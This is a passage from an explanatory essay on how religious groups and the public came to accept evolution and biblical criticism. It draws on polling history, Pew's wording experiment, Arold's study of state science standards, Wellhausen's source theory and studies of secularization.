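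The Swedish public learned of evolution in a similar form. According to *Den naturliga skapelsen*, Swedish writers of the 1860s seldom discussed the consequences of natural selection. Nils Lilja, a journalist and Church of Sweden bell-ringer, taught in popular lectures that divine love drove the world's development.

According to Macer's *Book review* of Ellegård's study, Unitarians and liberal Anglicans in Britain were generally favourable to evolution, Methodists and evangelical Anglicans opposed it, and Catholics fell in between. These groupings are rough. *Quaker responses to Darwin* criticises Ellegård for grouping Quakers with Baptists and Congregationalists, with whom they had little in common religiously, and for hardly distinguishing between two Quaker magazines with quite different readers.

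The largest churches accepted evolution slowly. Frederick Temple, who had defended it in a series of Oxford lectures in 1884, became Archbishop of Canterbury in 1896 with little protest. The Catholic Church said nothing definite about human evolution until 1950, when Pius XII allowed Catholics to discuss whether the human body had evolved, provided they believed that God creates each soul. In 1996 John Paul II called evolution "more than a hypothesis". The Catholic Church therefore took 91 years after the *Origin* to permit this discussion and 137 years to give evolution something like an endorsement.

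### The Scopes trial and American textbooks

American Protestants were more deeply divided, and they fought over the teaching of evolution in schools. For a long time, schools taught little about it. Arold (2022), in *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom*, cites a count showing that only a quarter of the biology textbooks published in the United States between 1900 and 1919 covered evolution, and none covered human evolution. Danish secondary schools, by contrast, were teaching evolution by the early 1900s, according to the Danish archive Darwinarkivet. In the 1920s, about a third of American textbooks covered human evolution. High schools were also expanding quickly, so many more families had a child who might learn about the idea in class.

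During the 1920s, legislators in at least 20 states considered bills to keep evolution out of public schools. Tennessee passed one, the Butler Act, in March 1925. The American Civil Liberties Union offered to defend any teacher who would test the law, and some businessmen in the town of Dayton, who wanted the publicity, persuaded a young teacher, John Scopes, to volunteer. The state's prescribed biology textbook covered evolution, so a teacher could hardly follow it without breaking the law.

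William Jennings Bryan joined the prosecution, and Clarence Darrow, the most famous defence lawyer in the country, questioned him about the Bible in front of reporters. The jury took nine minutes to convict Scopes. The Tennessee Supreme Court later overturned the conviction on a technicality but ruled that banning evolution from the state's schools was constitutional. Many newspapers treated the trial as a humiliation for Bryan's side, but the Butler Act stayed in force for 42 years.

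Publishers wanted to sell the same book in every state, and many played evolution down. Scopes had used a textbook whose 1926 revision avoided the word "evolution". Historians disagree about how much publishers cut overall, and Arold describes coverage as growing unevenly over the century. The clearest change came after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, which alarmed Americans about their science teaching. The Biological Sciences Curriculum Study, a federally funded group of biologists and teachers, produced textbooks in 1963 that made evolution a central theme. Evolution returned to the classroom just as young-earth creationism was reviving among conservative Protestants.

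Tennessee repealed the Butler Act in 1967, and a year later the US Supreme Court struck down a similar law in Arkansas. Creationists then lobbied for laws giving creation equal time in science lessons, which the Supreme Court ruled unconstitutional in 1987. In 2005 a federal judge stopped the school district of Dover, Pennsylvania, from requiring teachers to present an alternative to evolution called "intelligent design", the idea that an unnamed designer shaped living things.

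Many Americans still disagree with the courts about teaching creationism in public schools. In 2005, 61% of Americans told Gallup that schools should teach evolution and 54% said they should teach creationism, so some wanted both. More said they would be upset if schools taught evolution (34%) than creationism (22%). In June 2026, 51% of Americans told Research Co. that creationism should be part of their state's curriculum, and 32% disagreed. Canadians split almost evenly on the question.

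### What Americans tell pollsters

Gallup has asked Americans about human origins since 1982, and its *Evolution, Creationism, Intelligent Design* gives the whole series. Respondents choose one of three statements, which Branch quotes in *Creationism at a new low, according to Gallup*. Two begin "Human beings have developed over millions of years from less advanced forms of life", to which one adds "but God guided this process" and the other "but God had no part in this process". The third, creationist statement is that God created human beings "pretty much in their present form" and "at one time within the last 10,000 years or so".

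| Year | Created in present form | Evolved, God guided | Evolved, God had no part | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 44% | 38% | 9% | 9% |
| 1999 | 47% | 40% | 9% | 4% |
| 2012 | 46% | 32% | 15% | 7% |
| 2019 | 40% | 33% | 22% | 5% |
| 2024 | 37% | 34% | 24% | 5% |

The creationist share stayed between 40% and 47% for more than thirty years and has dipped only slightly below that since. Each survey has a margin of error of about four points, and Gallup's *Majority Still Credits God for Humankind, but Not Creationism* treats the changes since 2019 as insignificant. The share who think God had no part in human evolution changed the most, growing by 15 points in 42 years. Over the same period, creationism lost 7 points, and guided evolution and "no opinion" lost 4 each.

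The political scientist Jon Miller and his colleagues compiled a series that starts in 1985 and uses a plainer question. People could accept or reject the claim that human beings "developed from earlier species of animals", or say that they were unsure. According to the National Center for Science Education's *Evolution accepted by a majority of Americans at last*, acceptance and rejection were about equally common until 2007. Acceptance then became more common than rejection, and it became the majority view in 2016. In 2020, 52% accepted the statement and 36% rejected it.

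Other pollsters have recently reported much less opposition. Pew Research Center's *2023-24 Religious Landscape Study (RLS-III) Final Topline* (2025) covers 36,908 adults, far more than the other surveys. Branch reports in *Vast majority of Americans accept human evolution, new survey finds* that 33% of these adults said humans evolved through processes such as natural selection with no role for God or a higher power, 47% chose processes "guided or allowed by God or a higher power", and 17% said humans have always existed in their present form. In YouGov's *Public Perceptions of Evolution, Religion and Science 2023* (2024), a survey for the University of Birmingham, 14% of Americans disagreed that evolution can explain how all organisms, including humans, developed.

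| Poll of American adults | What people who reject evolution said | Reject | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Co., 2026 | God definitely or probably created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years | 39% | 47% |
| Gallup, 2024 | God created humans in much their present form within the last 10,000 years or so | 37% | 58% |
| Miller and colleagues, 2020 | Humans did not develop from earlier species of animals | 36% | 52% |
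| Pew Research Center, 2023–24 | Humans have existed in their present form since the beginning of time | 17% | 80% |
| YouGov, 2023 | Evolution cannot explain how all organisms, including humans, developed | 14% | 71% |

American opinion did not change by 20 points between these surveys. The switch from telephone to online interviews cannot explain the range either, because Research Co. found slightly more creationists in online interviews than Gallup did by telephone.

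A better explanation, as with the polls on the Earth's age, is the role each question gives God. Gallup's creationist answer gives God the largest role, while Pew's does not mention God, so a person who mainly wants to affirm a creator will probably choose guided evolution in Pew's poll. Pew's phrase "guided or allowed" also implies a smaller role for God than Gallup's "guided", so it includes believers who think that evolution ran by itself with God's permission.

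Many people also hold views that don't fit a single survey answer. When Gallup asked about evolution and creationism separately in 2007, 53% said evolution was definitely or probably true, and 66% said the same of creationism. These add up to 119%, so at least 19% must have said both were true. Such people may answer differently when the wording changes, without having changed their minds.

### Pew's wording experiment

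Pew Research Center tested the effect of wording directly in an experiment published in 2019. It randomly divided survey respondents into two groups. The first group had to say whether humans had evolved or had always existed in their present form. Only those who chose evolution then got a question about God's role. The other group saw all three options at once: evolution without God, evolution with God, and no evolution.

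In the two-step group, 31% said that humans had always existed in their present form, compared with 18% in the other group. The assignment was random, so the 13-point difference must come from the questions. Apparently, more than two fifths of the people who reject evolution in the two-step version would accept it if they could credit God in the same answer.

The effect was concentrated among the most religious groups, as Pew Research Center's *How highly religious Americans view evolution depends on how they're asked* shows. Creationist answers fell from 66% to 38% among white evangelical Protestants and from 59% to 27% among Black Protestants. White mainline Protestants answered much the same way under either format, as did people with no religious affiliation, 87% or 88% of whom accepted evolution.

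In an earlier experiment, in 2006, Pew asked half of its respondents about their belief in God before asking about evolution, on the theory that people who had already affirmed their faith would feel freer to accept the science. Asking about God first made no difference. Believers seem to need the chance to mention God in the answer about evolution itself.

Smaller choices in survey design can also affect the results. In Pew's surveys, acceptance of evolution rose from 51% in 2006 to 61% in 2009, but its researchers declined to call this a trend. The 2009 survey was entirely about science, which may have attracted people who liked the subject, and the question no longer introduced each view with "some people think". In 2013, Pew asked some people about "humans and other living things" and others about "animals and other living things". Among white evangelicals, 27% accepted evolution when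 asked about humans and 41% when asked about animals. White mainline Protestants, by contrast, were more likely to accept it when asked about humans.

A figure for how many Americans reject evolution means little without the survey question behind it. Roughly a sixth reject human evolution even when the question lets them say God played a part. A similar number reject it in some question formats and accept it in others. The higher figure, which includes both groups, is as valid as the lower one, because a belief that depends on how the question is asked is still a real belief. The responses teachers and politicians get also depend on how they raise the subject.

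Natural selection appears to have less public support than evolution in general. Pew's 80% includes everyone who thinks God guided evolution, the compromise that Asa Gray offered Darwin. Only a quarter to a third of Americans believe that humans evolved without God's involvement, the view closest to what most biologists teach. Ellegård found the same split between acceptance of common descent and acceptance of natural selection in the Victorian press.

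### How countries differ

Between October 2019 and March 2020, Pew asked people in 20 countries and territories whether "humans and other living things" had evolved or had existed in their present form since the beginning of time. The median share who accepted evolution was 74%. Branch lists the results in *Acceptance level of evolution in twenty countries*.

| Place | Say that humans and other living things have evolved |
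|---|---|
| Japan | 88% |
| Spain | 87% |
| Sweden | 85% |
| Germany | 81% |
| Canada | 77% |
| United Kingdom | 73% |
| Russia | 71% |
| South Korea | 70% |
| United States | 64% |
| Poland | 59% |
| India | 56% |
| Brazil | 54% |
| Malaysia | 43% |

The international survey measured American acceptance at 64%, compared with 80% in Pew's later national study, because the international survey used the older style of question. Measured acceptance might also be higher in other countries with the newer style, though the increase would probably be smaller where fewer people connect evolution with religion. The United States looked more unusual in 2005, when Miller compared 34 developed nations and found lower acceptance only in Turkey.

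Religion is the most obvious explanation. Pew Research Center's *Biotechnology Research Viewed With Caution Globally, but Most Support Gene Editing* reports that acceptance of evolution was higher among people with no religion than among Christians, by 35 percentage points in the United States and 33 in South Korea. How much religion matters to a person is at least as important as which religion it is. Among Canadian Christians, 89% of those who said religion was not very important to them accepted evolution, compared with 49% of those who said it was very important. About four in ten Muslims in Malaysia and Singapore accepted evolution. In Taiwan, acceptance was above 70% among Buddhists, Taoists and people without a religion, and 56% among Christians.

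Religious doctrine cannot fully explain why people reject evolution, because only 57% of Hindus in India accepted it, although Hindus have no equivalent of the dispute over Genesis. People with more education were more accepting in 18 of the 20 places, by between 8 percentage points in Japan and 27 in Singapore, and the difference remained when Pew looked only at religious people. A country where many adults left school early will therefore have lower acceptance, whatever its religion.

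The best attempt to separate these influences is a study by Kuschmierz, Beniermann and colleagues (2021), *European first-year university students accept evolution but lack substantial knowledge about it*. They gave 9,200 students in 26 countries the same questionnaire, which measured acceptance with eight statements about plants, animals and humans, and measured knowledge of evolution and religious faith on separate scales. Faith was the strongest predictor of acceptance, and knowledge had a much smaller effect. Once they accounted for both, the country a student lived in made almost no difference. Most students accepted evolution, but many did not understand it well, even among those studying biology.

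Even faith by itself accounted for only about a seventh of the variation between students, since its correlation with acceptance was −0.37 (which squares to about 0.14). First-year students are also young and educated, so the sample lacks much of the variation in age and schooling found between different countries' adults. The study is good evidence that European countries differ mainly in their people's faith rather than in some national attitude to Darwin, but it is weaker evidence about Malaysia or Brazil.

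Politics also divides Americans on evolution. In 2019, 83% of liberal Democrats accepted Miller's statement about earlier species, compared with 34% of conservative Republicans. The gap between the parties seems to have widened quickly, from 10 points in 2009 to 24 in 2013 in Pew's surveys. Religion explains part of the gap, because conservative Christians have moved towards the Republicans. But *Conflation between knowledge and acceptance may contribute to the knowledge gap* finds that in a group of atheists and agnostics, acceptance was also higher among more liberal respondents, while education made no difference to it.

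Party politics does little to explain why fewer Americans than Canadians accept evolution. In Research Co.'s 2026 poll, 62% of Canadians and 47% of Americans said that humans had evolved. Among Canadian Conservative voters the figure was 53%, much closer to that of American Democrats (57%) than to that of Republicans (39%).

### Did education change American minds?

Miller, Scott, Ackerman and their co-authors used a structural equation model to try to explain the rise in their own series. In such a model, researchers decide which factors might influence which others, then estimate the strength of each link from correlations in the data. Miller and colleagues credit the rise to growing university enrolment, exposure to college science courses, better general knowledge of science, and a decline in religious fundamentalism.

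The timing fits this explanation poorly. The share of Americans with a college degree almost doubled between 1988 and 2018, but acceptance of evolution was flat for about the first twenty of those years. It then rose from 40% to 54% in roughly a decade, according to the University of Michigan (2021). More education could still have been the cause if something else, perhaps the growing split between the parties, had held acceptance down until then. But the model uses surveys of different people, so it cannot show that college changed anyone's mind. People who already accept evolution may be more likely to take science courses.

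Fundamentalism is also difficult to treat as a separate cause. Miller and his colleagues measured it with five items, including a literal reading of the Bible and agreement that "We depend too much on science and not enough on faith". Someone who reads Genesis literally has more or less rejected human evolution already. Among the people who scored highest on this scale, about 30% of Americans, acceptance of evolution rose from 8% in 1988 to 32% in 2019. In a group of that size, that rise would add about 7 points to the national figure without anyone becoming less religious.

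Gallup's polls suggest a smaller rise. The combined share of respondents choosing either of its two evolutionary answers went from 50% in 2008 to 55% in 2019, about a third of the increase Miller's team reported for much the same period. Acceptance has probably grown in the United States, but Miller's word "surge" may be too strong.

Miller's group also followed about 5,000 members of Generation X from middle school to their late forties, which avoids comparing different people. According to the University of Michigan's *The evolving attitudes of Gen X toward evolution*, a third had no view on evolution when they were at school, and another 44% called it only probably true or probably false. Most of the change came in the 15 years after high school, when 28% settled on definitely true and 27% on definitely false. Over the next 15 years, these shares moved only to 30% and 23%.

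### An experiment with school standards

Benjamin Arold, an economist, used a better test of whether teaching changes belief. He studied changes in American states' science standards, which set out what public school pupils should learn. Between 2000 and 2009, 22 states expanded the coverage of evolution in their standards and 15 reduced it. Kansas, Mississippi and Florida made some of the largest additions, and Connecticut, Louisiana and Texas some of the largest cuts.

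A simple comparison of states would mislead, because places where people already accept evolution are more likely to teach it. Arold instead compared pupils who started high school in the same state just before and just after a reform, and set the difference against the change over the same years in states without one. In simplified form, his model is

belief = β × coverage + personal characteristics + state effect + cohort effect + survey-year effect + error

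Coverage runs from 0, for standards with no evolution or a creationist treatment of it, to 1, for very thorough coverage. The state effect removes permanent differences between states, and the cohort effect removes changes that affected the whole country. β is the effect of raising coverage from 0 to 1. The method assumes that the exact year of a reform was close to accidental. Arold argues that it was, because the year depended on when governors faced election and when school board members' terms ended.

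He linked the standards to three large national surveys. Full coverage raised the share of evolution questions that final-year pupils answered correctly by 5.8 percentage points, from an average of 32%. It raised the probability that they would accept evolution as adults by 33 points, in a sample where 58% did. It also made them more likely to work in the life sciences, mostly in biology. That increase was only 0.035 percentage points, but so few people have such jobs that it was a 23% rise.

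Arold then checked for effects that the reforms should not have had if his explanation was right. The reforms did not change pupils' knowledge of other scientific topics, or adults' religious and political views. They had no visible effect on pupils at private schools, which did not have to follow the standards, although that estimate is imprecise. These results make it hard to argue that the reforms merely coincided with a general change in attitudes to science or religion.

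The 33-point estimate rests on about 1,800 people, and its p-value of 0.003 implies a margin of error of roughly 22 points either way. It also describes a move from standards that score 0 to standards that score 1. The average pupil in the test sample already had standards that scored 0.65, and moving from there to 1 would raise adult acceptance by about 12 points. It is also a little strange that the reform had such a modest effect on what pupils knew but such a large one on what they believed years later. Perhaps they forgot the details but remembered that their school had treated evolution as established science.

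The effect was large for people raised as mainline Protestants. It was much smaller for those raised as evangelicals, who tended to reject evolution anyway, and for those raised without a religion, who tended to accept it. Schools seem to have had most influence on pupils whose families had not already given them a firm view of evolution. Since the reforms did not make people less religious, many of those they persuaded presumably combined evolution with belief in God.

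### What people assume about believers

Most people underestimate how many religious people accept evolution. The University of Birmingham's *Evolution, religion and science* describes the survey behind the YouGov figures, a survey of more than 2,000 people in each of seven countries. In Britain, 76% of religious or spiritual people agreed that evolution can explain how all organisms, including humans, developed. Yet 62% of the public thought that a religious person would find evolutionary science difficult to accept. Majorities in the other countries thought the same, and many of the people who thought so were religious themselves.

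In the United States, 65% of religious or spiritual people agreed that evolution explains the development of all organisms, and 19% disagreed. When YouGov asked about their own beliefs, 68% said they did not find evolution difficult to accept.

The comparison is not quite exact, because a person can find an idea difficult and still accept it, and "religious or spiritual" includes many people with only a loose attachment to a church. Someone who hears "a religious person" may picture a devout evangelical, and the assumption is often correct for that group.

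Other surveys have found a similar pattern, however. When Pew asked about science and religion in general, a median of 53% across its 20 countries and territories saw a conflict between them, but only 11% said that science often conflicted with their own religious beliefs. Americans who seldom or never attended services were the most likely to see a conflict. Christianity Today (2015) reports that 73% of them said that science and religion often conflict, compared with 50% of those who attended every week.

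The popular picture of believers as people who reject evolution therefore fits only a minority of them, and it may help keep that minority as large as it is. The researchers who ran Pew's wording experiment suspected that some religious people avoid saying that humans evolved because it would put them on the secular side of a cultural divide. If so, a churchgoer who wrongly thinks that everyone else in the congregation rejects evolution has a reason to reject it too, or at least to tell a pollster that they do.

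## Biblical criticism and the decline of religious belief

Biblical criticism is the analysis of who wrote the books of the Bible, when, and from what sources. Its findings put the authority of the whole Bible in doubt, whereas Darwin contradicted only a few chapters of Genesis. In the early 1860s many English clergymen found the critics more alarming than the *Origin*, partly because most of the critics were themselves clergymen or professors of theology.

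### What the scholars found

Jewish and Christian tradition credited Moses with the first five books of the Bible, the Pentateuch, although Deuteronomy describes his death. In 1753 Jean Astruc, a physician to Louis XV, noticed that some passages of Genesis call God *Elohim* ("God"), while others use the personal name Yahweh, which English Bibles usually print as "the LORD". He sorted the passages into columns by name and found that many of the book's repetitions disappeared. Astruc wanted to defend Moses, who he thought had compiled Genesis from older documents.

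The two sources are easiest to see in the story of Noah's Flood, which gives most of its details twice.

| Detail | Source that says Yahweh | Source that says Elohim |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Seven pairs of each clean kind, one pair of the others (7:2) | One pair of every kind (6:19) |
| Water | Rain (7:12) | Springs of the deep and windows of the sky (7:11) |
| Duration | Forty days and nights of rain (7:12) | Waters high for 150 days (7:24) |
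| Ending | Noah sacrifices some of the clean animals (8:20) | God makes a covenant and sets the rainbow as its sign (9:8–17) |

Each column makes sense on its own. Noah can sacrifice animals in the Yahweh version because he has spares, whereas in the Elohim version a sacrifice would have wiped out a species. The division isn't perfect. In 7:8–9, clean and unclean animals enter in twos "as God had commanded", which mixes the two versions. Scholars usually attribute such verses to the editor who joined the sources.

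Critics of the method objected that anyone can make a theory work by blaming an editor for the verses that don't fit. Its defenders replied that the names of God, the contradictions, the repetitions and the vocabulary mostly divide the text in the same places. In 1890 the American scholar George Foot Moore compared the supposed editor of the Pentateuch to Tatian, a second-century Syrian Christian who wove the four Gospels into a single narrative and whose sources survive.

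Nineteenth-century scholars distinguished four main sources in the Pentateuch, and in 1878 Julius Wellhausen argued for a particular order of composition. In the books of Samuel and Kings, admirable people sacrifice at altars all over the country, apparently unaware of any law against it. Deuteronomy restricts sacrifice to a single place, and the priestly laws in Leviticus presuppose that restriction. Wellhausen concluded that Deuteronomy dated from the seventh century BC and the priestly laws from after the Babylonian exile, which placed most of the law of Moses near the end of ancient Israel's history. Since the 1970s scholars have disputed his dates and the number of sources. But as with Kelvin and the age of the Earth, an error in the details did not revive the traditional view, and few scholars outside conservative religious institutions now think that Moses wrote the Pentateuch.

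David Friedrich Strauss applied similar methods to the Gospels in *The Life of Jesus* (1835). Earlier German scholars had explained the miracles as natural events that witnesses misunderstood. Strauss found that the Gospel accounts contradicted each other, and argued that early Christians had created many of the stories in good faith from their expectations of the Messiah. Scholars later concluded that Matthew and Luke had copied much of their material from Mark, so three of the four Gospels were not independent of one another.

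No single observation settled these questions, and nobody has found a separate copy of any of the Pentateuch's sources, so there is no obvious date from which to measure how long acceptance took. The usual starting points are Astruc's book for the existence of the sources and Wellhausen's for their order and date.

### From the German universities to the Vatican

German Protestant universities accepted the method first. Johann Gottfried Eichhorn developed Astruc's analysis in the 1780s, and by the early nineteenth century many German theologians assumed that the Pentateuch had several sources. Most of Wellhausen's German colleagues accepted his order of the sources within about 15 years. They included Franz Delitzsch of Leipzig, a conservative who conceded much of the case in his seventies.

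Governments appointed the professors, which protected them from church courts but not from politics. Strauss lost his teaching post at Tübingen soon after his book appeared. In 1839 the government of Zurich made him a professor, then pensioned him off before he could lecture. The appointment helped provoke an uprising that brought down the government that September. Wellhausen resigned his chair of theology in 1882 because he felt he was making his students unfit for the ministry.

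In England the dispute began in 1860 with *Essays and Reviews*, a collection by six clergymen and a layman. Benjamin Jowett, one of the clergymen, urged readers to interpret the Bible like any other book. A church court convicted two other contributors, Rowland Williams and Henry Wilson, and suspended them for a year. In 1864 the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, made up largely of lay judges, overturned the verdict. Nearly 11,000 of about 25,000 clergymen signed a protest declaring their belief in the inspiration of the whole Bible and in eternal punishment. The following year the Privy Council also voided the dismissal of John Colenso, the Bishop of Natal, who had calculated that the 600,000 fighting men of Exodus implied a wandering population of at least two million, far more than the desert could support.

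The courts had decided what a clergyman could say without losing his job, but belief changed later. Edward Pusey, a leader of the protest, was Professor of Hebrew at Oxford until he died in 1882. His successor, Samuel Driver, published a textbook in 1891 that accepted the main lines of Wellhausen's theory. By then Charles Gore and other High Church Anglicans, Pusey's natural heirs, had also come to allow criticism of the Old Testament. Educated Anglican clergy had taken about 30 years from the publication of *Essays and Reviews* to accept such criticism.

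Presbyterian churches also disciplined scholars for biblical criticism, and the Privy Council could not overrule them. The Free Church of Scotland removed William Robertson Smith from his chair at Aberdeen in 1881, after a dispute that began with his article "Bible" in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. In 1902 its successor declined to prosecute George Adam Smith for similar views. American Presbyterians suspended Charles Briggs of Union Theological Seminary from the ministry in 1893, and the seminary cut its ties with the denomination to keep him. By 1924 more than 1,200 Presbyterian ministers had signed a statement that their Church could not require belief in an error-free Bible. Southern Baptists and other conservative Protestants never made that change, and many of their seminaries still teach that Moses wrote the Pentateuch.

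The Catholic Church took 36 years to move from condemning modern biblical criticism to permitting it. In 1907 it condemned 65 propositions, many of them about the Bible, and Pius X called the movement behind them "the synthesis of all heresies". It excommunicated Alfred Loisy, the best-known Catholic critic, in 1908, and from 1910 until 1967 it required priests and seminary teachers to swear an oath against such ideas. In 1943 Pius XII told Catholic scholars to study the languages and literary forms of the biblical writers, and in 1948 the Vatican's Biblical Commission confirmed that they could discuss the sources of the Pentateuch. The 1943 change came 190 years after Astruc's work and 65 years after Wellhausen's.

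Acceptance of these findings among ordinary churchgoers is much harder to date. Many ministers learned about the sources at college but seldom mentioned them from the pulpit. Pollsters rarely ask who wrote the Pentateuch, but since 1976 Gallup has asked Americans to choose between three descriptions of the Bible. The share who called it the actual word of God, to be taken literally, fell from 38% in 1976 to 20% in 2022. The share who called it a book of fables, legends, history and moral precepts recorded by man rose from 13% to 29%. About half chose the third description, that God inspired the Bible but not everything in it is literally true. People who chose that answer could still believe that Moses wrote the whole Pentateuch.

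### Why English secularists lost their faith

Many people assume that discoveries like these caused the decline in churchgoing. Huxley thought that historians and philologists would have arrived at agnosticism even if physical science had not existed. The sociologist Susan Budd tested such claims by studying what unbelievers said had changed their minds. In a 1967 article and her book *Varieties of Unbelief* (1977), she examined the lives of 150 secularists, mostly through obituaries in the movement's journals, along with 200 shorter biographies. The cases date from 1850 to 1960, most of them from between 1870 and 1910. She also read the minute-books of secularist societies, according to Hebblethwaite's *Traditions of Unbelief in England*.

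Secularists repeatedly gave three kinds of reason for losing their faith: they had read the Bible itself and rationalist books, especially Thomas Paine's *The Age of Reason*; they thought that Christian doctrines were wicked and that ministers sided with the powerful; and they rejected the belief in immortality. Working men resented having to attend church to get charity, or to hide their opinions to keep their jobs. Hardly any secularists mentioned reading Darwin or Huxley before they lost their faith, and few mentioned the German biblical critics. Most left religion between the ages of 30 and 50.

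Budd's sample is seriously biased. Larsen (2001) points out in *The Regaining of Faith* that secularist journals did not print obituaries of people who had gone back to Christianity. Thomas Cooper, a radical who had lectured to working-class audiences on Strauss's *Life of Jesus*, returned to Christianity in 1856 and became a popular defender of it. The obituaries also cover mostly men and mostly committed members, who may have given the reasons their movement admired.

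Moral and intellectual objections also overlap in this evidence more than they seem to. Paine was angry above all with the churches, and Ryrie (2019) places him in a centuries-old tradition of angry unbelief. But the second part of *The Age of Reason* argues at length that Moses could not have written the Pentateuch. Readers who lost their faith because of Paine had therefore met a rough version of biblical criticism, even if they had never heard of Wellhausen.

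Arguments of any kind seem to have mattered less in the twentieth century. Among 98 British atheists from modest backgrounds whose memoirs and oral-history interviews cover the 1890s to 1980, nearly two thirds regarded religion as irrelevant to their lives, and fewer than a fifth gave rationalist reasons. Four fifths were atheists by the age of 20, and many came from homes where religion had been weak. The historian Callum Brown collected 85 life stories of people who had moved away from Christianity, mostly since the 1960s. He connects these departures with changes in sexual behaviour and the family, according to the Sea of Faith Network's *Becoming Atheist by Callum G. Brown*. Ryrie reports that the interviewees generally recalled adopting their new ethics before they left their churches.

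### Belief among scientists

If scientific knowledge weakens belief, scientists should be less religious than other people. James Leuba, an American psychologist, wrote to 1,000 scientists in 1914 and asked whether they believed in a God who answers prayer and in personal immortality. About three quarters replied, and 42% of them believed in such a God. Leuba repeated the survey in 1933. Brown (2003), in *The Conflict Between Religion and Science*, gives these results for belief in God:

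| Field | More eminent, 1914 | More eminent, 1933 | Less eminent, 1914 | Less eminent, 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical scientists | 34% | 17% | 50% | 43% |
| Biologists | 17% | 12% | 39% | 31% |
| Sociologists | 19% | 13% | 29% | 30% |
| Psychologists | 13% | 12% | 32% | 13% |

Leuba thought eminent scientists were less likely to believe mainly because they were more independent-minded, and that knowledge had a smaller effect. He attributed the differences between fields to how far each had extended the idea of natural law, which psychologists applied even to the mind. Historians were also included in his 1914 survey, and 48% of them believed, the highest share of any group. Few of them can have studied the Bible professionally, but the figure is not evidence that training in historical method was especially bad for faith.

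Edward Larson and Larry Witham repeated Leuba's questions in the 1990s. In 1996, 39% of a sample of 1,000 scientists believed in a God who answers prayer, almost the same as in 1914. Among eminent scientists, Larson and Witham report that belief fell from 28% in 1914 to 15% in 1933, and to 7% of the National Academy of Sciences members who replied in 1998, although American Scientist's *Evolution, Religion and Free Will* puts the 1933 figure at 13%.

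The series probably exaggerates the decline, because the Academy is far more selective than Leuba's list of eminent scientists, which included about a fifth of the people in his directory. The 28% also comes from only half of his 1914 sample, and the figure for the whole sample is 32%. Brown also found a problem with the 1996 comparison. Larson and Witham surveyed biologists, mathematicians, physicists and astronomers, but Leuba's largest group was probably chemists, and his sample also included many engineers.

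Leuba's wording also excludes anyone who believes in a God who does not answer prayers. NCSE's *Do scientists really reject God* prefers Gallup's question about human origins. About 40% of scientists who were asked that question in the 1990s said God had guided evolution. *Ecklund vs Larson & Witham on Religion Among Elite Scientists* (Mooney 2010) recounts that the 7% was the best-known figure for elite scientists until the sociologist Elaine Ecklund published a newer survey. Ecklund questioned almost 1,700 natural and social scientists at leading American universities. About 34% did not believe in God, 30% said there was no way to know, and the rest had some form of belief.

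American scientists are less religious than other Americans, but science may not be the reason. Ecklund found that they came disproportionately from homes where religion mattered little, and that their upbringing was among the best predictors of their present beliefs. Her later international work found that scientists were more religious than the general population in some places, including Hong Kong, where 39% of scientists called themselves religious, compared with 20% of the population.

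### How fast religion declines

Secularization is the decline of religious belief, practice and authority in a society. Voas measured its pace in *The Rise and Fall of Fuzzy Fidelity in Europe*, using a 2002–03 survey of 21 European countries. He combined answers about affiliation, attendance, prayer and the importance of religion into one scale, then compared people by year of birth. In every country, later generations were less religious than earlier ones. The gap between people born in the late 1920s and those born in the early 1980s averaged one point on the scale, and in two thirds of the countries it was between 0.88 and 1.27. On this scale, young Italians were closer to elderly Swedes than to their own grandparents.

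A single survey cannot show whether people become more religious as they age, but Voas gives several reasons to doubt that they do. The curves have no jumps at the ages when people marry or have children, older Israelis in the same survey were no more religious than younger ones, and studies that track the same generations in Britain and Germany find little change with age.

Many Europeans are neither religious nor wholly secular. They may identify with a church and marry in it, but religion hardly affects their lives. Voas calls this "fuzzy fidelity" and treats it as a stage in the decline of religion. His model begins with 95% of people religious, 1% secular and 4% in between. The religious share then falls along an S-shaped curve slightly faster than the secular share rises, so the middle group grows for several generations and then shrinks. The whole process takes about 200 years. Most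 countries fit the curve well, with France and Denmark among the exceptions. But the data for each country cover only 60 years of births, which the model places wherever they fit best on the 200-year curve.

Jörg Stolz and three colleagues extended the idea beyond Europe in 2025, using surveys of 111 countries and territories to compare adults under 40 with older ones. They propose that successive generations first attend services less, then consider religion less important, and finally stop identifying with it (Hackett 2025, *How religion declines around the world*). In Senegal, 78% of older adults attend weekly and younger adults are 14 points less likely to, but nearly all adults of any age are Muslims who consider religion very important. In Denmark, few people of any age attend, but 79% of older adults identify with a religion and younger adults are 26 points less likely to.

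The sequence does not fit Israel or several post-communist countries with Orthodox or Muslim majorities, where nationalism has revived religion. For most other countries, the evidence still compares young and old people at a single point in time. Nuffield College's *New study reveals religion declines across generations in three steps* mentions checks against other surveys in 58 countries, but only 17 had at least five rounds of data. It is unclear whether Muslim-majority countries and India will move beyond the early stage. The University of Oxford's *Global study uncovers common three-stage sequence in religious decline* cautions that the world as a whole may become more religious for a while because the most religious countries have the most children.

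In the United States, the decline has recently slowed or stopped. According to The Week (2025), the share of adults with no religion rose from 16% in 2007 to 29% in 2023–24, while the Christian share fell from 78% to 62%. But Christianity Daily's *7 in 10 Americans Identify With a Religion* (2026) reports that 70% identified with a religion in 2026, compared with 71% in 2020. PRRI (2026) surveyed 40,000 adults in 2025 and also found little change from 2024.

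Cooperman (2026), in *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults*, finds no clear evidence that any generation has become more religious. Pew Research Center's *Religion Holds Steady in America* shows that 83% of the oldest adults identified with a religion in 2025, compared with 55% of those born between 1995 and 2002. Both shares had barely changed since 2020, whereas in earlier years every generation had become less religious as it aged.

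The generational decline could therefore still be under way. A little over 1% of American adults die each year. If the young people who replace them are about 28 points less likely to have a religion, the share of adults with a religion falls by roughly a third of a point a year, or two points in six years. Polls of this kind can easily miss a change that small. The net loss of faith among people who were already adults, however, seems to have stopped since 2020.

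### Rival explanations

The political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart argued in *Sacred and Secular* (2004) that people need religion less when their lives are secure. Countries with longer life expectancy and better welfare do tend to be less religious. *Secularization in Europe* (Voas and Doebler 2011) found clear signs of religious decline in 31 of the rich countries it reviewed, and only the United Arab Emirates seemed unlikely to secularize in the foreseeable future. The United States is harder for the theory to explain because it long remained religious despite its wealth. Norris and Inglehart replied that Americans have a weak welfare state and therefore feel less secure than their average income suggests.

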